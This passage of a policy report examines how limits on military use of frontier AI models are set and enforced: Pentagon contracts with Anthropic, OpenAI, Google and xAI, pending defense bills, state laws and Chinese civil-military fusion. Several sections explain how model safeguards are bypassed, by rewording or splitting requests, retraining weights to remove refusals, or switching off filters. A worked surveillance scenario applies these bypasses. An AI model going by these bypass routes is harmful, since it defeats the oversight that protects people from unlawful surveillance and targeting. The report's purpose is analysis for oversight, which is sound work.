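The PLA can punish its suppliers. It reportedly barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year after the company submitted falsified bidding documents, despite its importance to the PLA's DeepSeek projects. But falsified paperwork is easier to prove than responsibility for a dangerous fault in a model, which could lie with the developer, the integrator, the unit that retrained the model or the officer who trusted it. No public case appears to show how the PLA would divide the blame. The Party also controls the courts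 and the press, so a victim or a dissenting engineer would have nowhere independent to complain.

### Whether the United States is moving toward fusion

The United States has also been bringing its technology companies and armed forces closer together. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise it on technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work inside combatant commands. The Pentagon has begun to buy shares in companies it considers important, and in 2025 it invested $400 million in the rare-earths miner MP Materials.

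Like fusion, these arrangements let the military draw on civilian expertise before it knows exactly what it wants to buy, and they give companies an early view of military needs. They also create conflicts of interest. An executive who advises the Army on technology may benefit if it buys more of his company's products, and an engineer who works alongside a command may find it awkward to report that his employer's model is unsuitable.

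Government ownership comes closest to the Chinese approach, because a large shareholder can influence a company's decisions without negotiating a contract. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported in June that a Senate defense panel wanted to put safeguards on the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings. A stake in a frontier developer would raise more questions about AI safety than a stake in a mining company, because it would give the Pentagon an interest in both the developer's profits and its usage policy.

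The comparison between the United States and China fails when a company and the military disagree. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued the government, and employees of rival companies openly supported it. The company remains barred from military contracts but still sells Claude to other customers. No similar case has come to light in China, where the Party that runs the army also has power over companies, their investors and the courts.

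The United States and China differ less in how they buy military AI. Most of China's documented purchases are ordinary contracts that firms compete for. The Pentagon demands that American developers allow "any lawful use", which would mean giving up limits that Chinese developers do not appear to have claimed. If the Pentagon bought large stakes in frontier developers before Congress had set rules for them, American companies would also find it harder to refuse its demands.

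## The case for limits set by law and independent oversight

Some legislators and legal scholars think Congress, rather than the Pentagon or its suppliers, should decide what a military AI model may do, and should set those limits in statute. They also want someone outside both the company and the chain of command to check that the military observes them.

### Why a contract is a weak place for a public rule

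A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change it in private. If OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to delete the secret "System Oversight" section from their agreement, the people it protects would probably never find out. Even Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, has had to wait to see how officials will word new clauses.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, made a broader case for legal limits and independent oversight in March 2026. Its report, *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), found that the Pentagon often hides from Congress and the public which systems it is adopting, how well they work and whether their use follows the laws of war. The Pentagon's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. The Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to monitor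 its systems, because many are proprietary and their makers may hold that data. Industry leaders have also gained influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees the products they sell.

Toh and Ayoub also describe purchases that went badly. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The Army never got an effective prototype and has since reassigned the contract to the defense company Anduril. Autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, and fairly basic jamming defeated them. Neither case involved a frontier model, but both are reasons to doubt that a buyer and a seller will find a product's faults before committing to it.

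These failures show a need for outside scrutiny, but they don't show that Congress would provide it well. The Federation of American Scientists also wants enforceable safeguards to back up company promises. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in this year's defense bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

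A new legal prohibition would narrow every contract containing the "any lawful use" clause at once, because the clause permits whatever the law permits. No company would have to renegotiate or risk losing its business. Supporters of a statute could make more of this advantage.

### What Congress has already required

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set military policy and authorise spending. The fiscal year 2026 version, enacted in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Most of the important ones require the Pentagon to write rules or report to Congress, but let it decide the content of the rules.

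One provision requires the Pentagon's chief AI officer to lead a team that will write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress set no passing score. The team has until June 2027 to finish it. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and developers will have replaced most of today's frontier models by then.

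This duty applies to models the Pentagon uses, whoever made them, so it should cover the Army's CamoGPT as well as the commercial models on GenAI.mil. But it covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, and it excludes systems used only for research and testing. A targeting tool for 50 analysts could therefore be exempt from the required assessment. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

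A second provision requires security standards for contractors that develop, deploy or host AI. The Pentagon must add these standards to its purchasing regulations "or take other similar action". The second option matters because those regulations do not cover the agreements used for the 2025 frontier awards. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefit of better security against the drawback of slowing AI down, and Hegseth's January memorandum suggests it will favour speed.

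The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

Congress created a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI and report by 31 January 2027, but gave it no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed.

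Congress can be much more direct. The same act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek, and the ban may complicate US Cyber Command's plan to be ready to run Chinese open-source models.

### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The full Senate then voted 50–46 on taking up the committee's bill, which was not enough to proceed, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The two chambers could still negotiate a final bill from the House's text and the committee's.

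In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared those two versions. Congress does not appear to have released a final text by 5 December, so none of the provisions described here is yet law.

**The Senate committee's bill** would regulate military AI in far more detail than any earlier defense act. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

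The record-keeping rule would be hard to meet in full with a frontier model, because not even the developer can fully explain how it reaches an answer. A record of what the model received, what it recommended and what the operator did is feasible and would still help an investigator. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check systems under realistic conditions. But the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the requirement may have little effect unless Congress restores the money.

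The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

These last two bans resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up, but the weapons ban is much weaker. It repeats the standard in Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also left unclear whether officials could still waive the review of a new weapon. One critic of the administration's similarly vague promise of oversight told Small Wars Journal (2026) that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these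 systems".

The Arms Control Association found the committee's text on surveillance less specific than other Democratic senators' proposals. A separate bill with more specific wording, the AI Guardrails Act, would require an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for using AI to monitor anyone in the United States and would prohibit monitoring based solely on constitutionally protected activity, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. That wording would address the bulk analysis of purchased data more directly, because an agency searching millions of people's records has no individual reason to suspect most of them.

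The House bill would require less than the Senate's. Its committee version would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous-weapons policy. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. This would probably make blame easier to assign, but the Pentagon would still write most of the rules. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as the more pro-industry chamber and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. The Senate's detailed requirements may therefore not survive negotiations.

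### Other proposals for weapons and targeting

Much of the Senate committee's text comes from a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026). Their bill would require the Pentagon to review any autonomous weapon or AI capability "to be utilized by the Department", with some exemptions, and to ensure that operators can shut down a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), covers AI "developed, acquired, or operated" by the Pentagon. Wording this broad would cover in-house models and open-weight downloads as well as purchased models.

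It would not obviously cover the CIA, or Los Alamos and the other nuclear-weapons laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy. A statute meant to bind every military and intelligence user would have to name these agencies too.

A bipartisan House proposal would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment, except in missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The proposal addresses semi-autonomous targeting, which human-rights groups say Anthropic's limits leave out. It is one of the most useful ideas before Congress, because commanders would know what they had to do and investigators could check whether they did it. Its drafters would still have to define a non-AI source, since software may already have sorted the images that a human analyst sees.

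Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate covers more than weapons. Its category of "high-consequence" uses includes intelligence support for lethal targeting, cyber operations and decisions made under time pressure. Frontier models are more likely to be used for this work than to steer a missile. However, the defense secretary would decide which uses to designate, so the official the law is meant to restrain would have considerable control over what it covers.

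### The October bill on frontier contractors

In October 2026 Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would regulate suppliers instead of military users. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

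The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of learning that it was material.

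These duties would be mandatory, but the security guidance the Pentagon would also issue would be voluntary. The reports would improve on the "risk forecasting" in the 2025 agreements because they would cover actual events and have deadlines. But they would still be self-reports sent to the customer. The proposal would not limit what the Pentagon does with a model.

The threshold would also leave gaps. A developer that reaches the military only through an integrator, as Anthropic did before July 2025, may have no Pentagon deal of its own to count. A developer whose open weights the military downloads for free would not be covered either. Companies could dispute whether even the 2025 awards meet the threshold, because their $200 million was a ceiling and not a guarantee.

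The proposal may not need a separate vote. The committee's defense bill, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), already has a section on insider-threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### How general AI laws treat the military

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Mistral still has duties under the Act for the general-purpose models it sells to the public, and the French forces may benefit indirectly from its work to meet them. But a version built only for those forces falls outside the Act.

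California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate large frontier developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Selling to the Pentagon does not exempt a company from either law, so the military gets a model whose developer has at least published a safety framework.

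Neither state can regulate how the armed forces use that model. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secret contract can override part of the law. Congress could also use the fiscal 2027 defense bill to override state AI laws altogether, an idea it dropped shortly before passing last year's bill.

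The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

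The Accord does not appear to cover military deployments. An auditor could examine how OpenAI trains and secures its models, but would need clearance and the Pentagon's permission to see how a model behaves on a classified network. Only four of the six companies that made the auditor commitment are among the eight that signed classified-network agreements in May. The other four signers, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, are not part of the commitment. Anthropic is part of it but cannot sell to the military.

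The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in a report on AI preparedness (CNAS 2025) that voluntary information-sharing by AI companies would probably not be enough as transparency became more burdensome for them. The Accord has the same weakness, though it could still produce auditors with the skills a later law would need.

### Which channels each rule reaches

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who must act | Channels it reaches | What escapes |
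|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 model assessments | Law; first assessments due by January 2028 | The Pentagon | Contracting, licensing and the Pentagon's own laboratories | Systems with under 500 users a year; research-only systems; Energy Department laboratories |
| Senate fiscal 2027 bill | Approved in committee | The Pentagon | Contracting, licensing and the Pentagon's own laboratories | Probably the CIA and Energy Department laboratories |
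| House fiscal 2027 bill | Passed by the House | The Pentagon | Any channel that supplies AI for the use of force | Whatever the Pentagon's new policy leaves out |
| October 2026 Senate bill | Proposed | Contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more | Large defense contracts and licences | Smaller deals, open-weight developers and government laboratories |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties still to come | Suppliers and users of civilian AI | None, if the system is exclusively military | Military systems from every channel |
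| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force; in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Contracting and licensing, through the developer's general duties | Military use and government laboratories |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Contracting and licensing, through the developer's internal controls | Apparently, all military deployments |

None of these rules governs how China's military uses AI under civil-military fusion. For US forces, most of the rules that would restrict use are still bills, and those already in force mainly require publishing, assessing or reporting. Government laboratories benefit most from this gap, because laws about vendors don't apply to them.

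### Objections to relying on Congress

Law is slow, as the fiscal 2026 deadlines show. But Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Congress has done most of its successful AI lawmaking through the annual defense bill, which gives it a regular chance to correct mistakes. Internal policy is not always faster, since the Pentagon took 11 years to replace its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them.

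Legislators also know little about what they are regulating. Even Senator Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, complained about the lack of detail on testing and safeguards. Congress can make the Pentagon more forthcoming by withholding money. Senate Bill 4784 would withhold 15% of the funds for one data and AI programme until the Pentagon's AI office briefed two committees. Congress could also withhold funds until it received test results on frontier models. Even so, a classified briefing informs only a few legislators, and they need technical staff who can tell when an answer is incomplete.

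The strongest objection to legal limits is that they would not bind China. Checking every AI-generated target against another source takes time, and an enemy that skipped the check might strike first. Congress can reduce this disadvantage with narrow exemptions, such as the one for missile defense. Some safeguards would also help US forces fight, because a commander gains little from a fast system that picks the wrong target. Chinese military researchers have found the same fault in DeepSeek. The objection barely applies to limits on domestic surveillance, because monitoring Americans without individual suspicion would do little to help the United States win a war with China.

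## Do limits on use still hold inside classified networks?

Congress has yet to pass most of the limits its members have proposed, so the restrictions on US military users still come largely from how the developer trains its model and what its contracts say. Both are harder to rely on in classified networks, where the developer usually can't see what users ask the model and may have no way to intervene.

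### What could stop a forbidden use

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it continues on an isolated network without the developer's help. But the model has only the information its user provides, so it cannot check whether an analyst has a warrant. A user may also get around a refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. Anyone with the weights and the skill can retrain the model to stop refusing.

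Filters catch some of what training misses. They are separate programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Whoever runs the system can loosen a filter or switch it off without changing the model. Monitoring uses similar software to record or flag suspicious requests but doesn't block them, so it helps only if someone reads the records and is free to act on them.

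A contract term forbids a use but doesn't physically prevent it. If the customer breaches the term, the vendor has to find out and then complain, sue or end the agreement. The laws that bind the military apply whichever model it chooses, but a commander, lawyer, inspector or judge still has to learn of a violation and have the authority to stop it.

| Restriction | Defense contracting | Commercial licensing | Government laboratory | Civil-military fusion |
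|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, before delivery | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone who retrains them | The original developer, then laboratory staff | The developer, then the contractor or military unit |
| Filters | Whoever the contract names | The developer or cloud firm; for open-weight models, the user | The laboratory | The contractor or military unit |
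| Monitoring | The government, the developer or both | The developer or cloud firm; for open-weight models, the user | The laboratory and its auditors | The contractor or military unit |
| Contract terms | Both sides, by negotiation | Mostly the developer | The developer of any outside model | The buyer and contractor, plus the developer's licence |
| The user's law | Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's lawyers | The same, for a US user | The same, for a US laboratory | The Party and the state |

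### What Anthropic could see and control

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out undisputed facts about Claude's safeguards in its August 2026 ruling. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts.

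The usage policy's two prohibitions were purely contractual. Once a Claude model is deployed, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

In March, before the court gave its account, Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic as having more control. He wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is better evidence because Mowshowitz relied partly on private sources, while the court relied on sworn declarations that the government had strong reason to challenge but didn't.

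These facts undermine the Pentagon's fear, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time". The government gave the district court no evidence that the company could affect a model already in use. In the appeals court, its lawyers argued more plausibly that the software might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer could train such a restriction into a model before delivering it, and the restriction would work without any connection to the developer.

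The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument when it ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He was describing refusals that Claude learned in training. The other court's finding that the limits were purely contractual concerned the usage policy, which could not itself stop Claude from doing anything.

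This does not show that Anthropic had trained its two prohibitions into Claude Gov. The incident the government repeatedly cited in the district court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. The D.C. Circuit also cited Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that training teaches Claude general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. A model with those principles might refuse to profile citizens, but neither court found that Claude Gov would.

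These facts also weaken Anthropic's position. If the company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, its ban on mass surveillance protected Americans only as long as the Pentagon kept its word. After the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude. According to The Intercept, Amodei later told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic cannot easily argue both that its limits were too weak to obstruct an operation and that they strongly protected the public.

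Still, the contractual limits probably had some effect. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove them, which suggests its officials were unwilling to ignore them. The limits also bound Palantir, which has its own lawyers, and anyone inside the system who saw a violation could cite a written rule.

### OpenAI's attempt to enforce its limits

OpenAI said it had found a way to check whether limits on use hold inside classified networks. Its agreement with the Pentagon dates from 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

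OpenAI argued that rival developers had relied too heavily on usage policies, and that its own limits were easier to enforce. It would provide its models only through the cloud and run its own "safety stack", a set of protections including classifiers. It would keep "full discretion" over the stack and update the classifiers, which would let it verify independently that nobody was crossing the red lines. Engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would also take part. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

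If the arrangement works as OpenAI described, it is considerably better than an unmonitored promise. But a cleared engineer who noticed a violation could not tell the public, and might be unable to give details to most of OpenAI's managers. The company's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, a drastic step that it might hesitate to take over a single analyst's misconduct.

Cloud deployment is also less of a barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract does not allow. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but while a drone is connected, a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the instruction. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference because the military would run such models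 in the cloud anyway.

The public cannot check how much access OpenAI has because the "System Oversight" section of its contract is redacted. That section might give OpenAI broad rights to inspect the military's use of its models, or it might only describe how the Pentagon oversees itself. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept (2026) that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The company also said it had rejected a Pentagon draft seeking "minimal refusal rates".

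Trump's June memorandum has made OpenAI's discretion less secure. It told agencies to prevent the military's work from being blocked and the system from being changed without approval, and a classifier that OpenAI can update at will could do either. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the agreement has changed as a result.

The September court ruling adds a legal risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) highlights the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in a narrower reading. But if Henderson is right, a developer takes a greater risk by building a filter that enforces its contract than by relying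 on a promise it cannot check. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

### Whether OpenAI's limits add anything to the law

OpenAI published some of the contract's wording, and critics quickly pointed out how much it leaves to existing law. The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The published clause therefore requires human control of a weapon only if another rule already does, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires just "appropriate levels of human judgment".

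*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that the weapons clause therefore achieves almost nothing. It makes the same criticism of the original surveillance clause, which lists the Fourth Amendment and several statutes that already bind the Pentagon. A promise to obey the law is especially weak in national security, because courts have settled so few of the legal questions. If the Pentagon does something that is only arguably illegal, it has not clearly breached a "lawful purposes" clause, and few people would have standing to bring a test case.

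OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. This protection would be valuable because Trump has ordered a rewrite of the autonomous-weapons directive. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's reading. Mowshowitz found that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected it. He thought it was arguable for the directive, which the contract cites by its 2023 date, but not for the surveillance laws.

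The amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March is stronger. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban explicitly covers tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

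Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, thought the amendment would go beyond current law if the Pentagon followed it in good faith. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, he also imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get round it. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which uses "surveillance" in a narrow technical sense that excludes the analysis of purchased records. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time. The lawyer could therefore claim that a single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque was not surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

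That reading is strained because the amendment expressly mentions purchased data, and a court might well reject it if the dispute ever reached one. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a more practical gap, because an analyst could collect Americans' data while officially looking for someone else. The amendment also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals," which, the former CIA lawyer notes, excludes undocumented immigrants and foreigners staying temporarily in the United States.

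Based on the published evidence, OpenAI's limits add very little to what the law already requires on autonomous weapons, but they do add meaningful restrictions on the use of purchased data. They also give the company a reason to build a filter that blocks prohibited uses, which may be harder to get around by argument than a contract clause.

The former CIA lawyer would prefer procedural limits, which would not depend on gaps in existing law. The developer could review new kinds of use and withdraw its product from bad ones, and people would have to be meaningfully involved in decisions about autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon would probably see a right to review new uses as the kind of company veto it refuses to accept.

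### Google and xAI gave up more control

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in late April. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording is weak because "appropriate" is undefined and the exception could be read to cover surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the contract might permit mass surveillance if an official reviewed every profile that Gemini wrote.

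The agreement also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites The Information, which first reported the deal, as saying that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. If that account is right, the Pentagon can weaken the filters that might have enforced Google's stated limits.

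Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He posted that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. More than 600 employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive. A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may be sincere, but under these terms it would depend on the Pentagon to honour that commitment.

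Much less is known about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI both agreed to terms similar to Google's, but OpenAI's published terms show that agreements described as similar can differ in important ways. xAI does not appear to have announced any red lines for its military work. The government does not appear to have released xAI's classified-network agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept control of its filters.

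### Two tests of a licence abroad

Two foreign cases show what happens when a customer appears to break a technology company's terms. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking them.

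Microsoft investigated again. Its president, Brad Smith, said in September that the company had examined its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content, which its privacy commitments protect. The records supported parts of the newspaper's report, showing that the Israeli defense ministry was using AI services as well as cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI subscriptions but continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

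Microsoft could therefore see how much its customer used its services and where, but not what was in the recordings or what the AI did with them. It acted because journalists had found sources inside the project. It could switch services off because they ran on its own computers. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so the cut-off probably disrupted the surveillance rather than ending it.

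Meta had even less control over ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT by further training an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. Meta called this use of Llama unauthorised, and its licence banned military use, but it could not cut off access by closing an account or switching off a server.

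The researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which Meta's head of AI research dismissed as a tiny amount, and Reuters could not establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service. The case is therefore weak evidence that Llama gave China an important military capability. It is much better evidence that the licence did little to restrain the researchers, who described their work in a published paper and seem to have suffered no consequences. Outsiders learned of the breach from that paper, and a team working in secret would not have published one.

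### One request through four channels

Suppose an analyst in a US military office has bought phone-location, web-browsing and shopping records covering everyone in one American city. The analyst asks a model to profile each resident, including their habits, associates and likely political views. Buying the data is lawful, according to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Fortune (2026). The office's lawyers might object under its internal rules, but only if someone consults them. The data broker doesn't know about the profiles.

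In **defense contracting**, the result depends on the supplier. Under Anthropic's old terms, the request would have breached the contract, and Claude Gov's training might have led it to refuse. If the model had complied, its monitor might have given the prompt a high risk score, but only the government's side could have read that score. Anthropic would have learned of the profiles only if somebody told the company.

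OpenAI's contract names purchased data, so the same request would probably breach it. OpenAI's classifiers might block the request, or a cleared engineer might notice it, but the analyst could try to avoid both by running separate searches instead of asking for profiles. An analyst at the National Security Agency could not use the service at all under the March terms. If a filter on Google's model blocked the work, the government could ask for changes to the filter, and Google would have no right to veto the work if it was lawful. For xAI, the public record shows no contractual obstacle beyond the law.

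**Commercial licensing** offers the best chance of stopping the analyst if the developer hosts the model. The developer's ordinary usage policy applies, and its real-time safeguards may detect the request and intervene. The developer might then know what the analyst had asked, although a cloud company in Microsoft's position might see only an unusual amount of computing. This protection is weaker if the Pentagon has replaced the standard terms, as it has tried to do on GenAI.mil. There is almost no protection if the office runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The model may still refuse, but the office can retrain it or download another one without the developer ever finding out.

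In a **government laboratory**, the model may still refuse the analyst's request because of its original training, or a filter added by the laboratory may block it. Laboratory staff may be able to read every word, as the Air Force could with NIPRGPT, so they are better placed to catch the analyst than Anthropic was. But if a commander ordered the profiles, the people reading the logs would answer to the same chain of command. An inspector general or a congressional committee could intervene if someone inside told them.

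Under **civil-military fusion**, a People's Liberation Army unit could make the same request about the residents of a Chinese city. Its contractor can install Qwen or DeepSeek on an isolated network and remove any refusals that block the work. The developer might not know the unit has the model. The contractor may know what the system is for, but it has a commercial reason to keep quiet and no independent regulator to tell. The unit's superiors could still forbid the work, but if they approved it, the residents would have almost no chance of discovering the profiles.

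## Can a supplier refuse a military demand?

A developer that cannot see what a military does with its model can still decline to sell it. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and the US government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite rulings on that response.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the company accepted "all lawful uses". From December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. In an August 2026 ruling on the dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these private talks stayed respectful.

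The public argument was sharper. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Press reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

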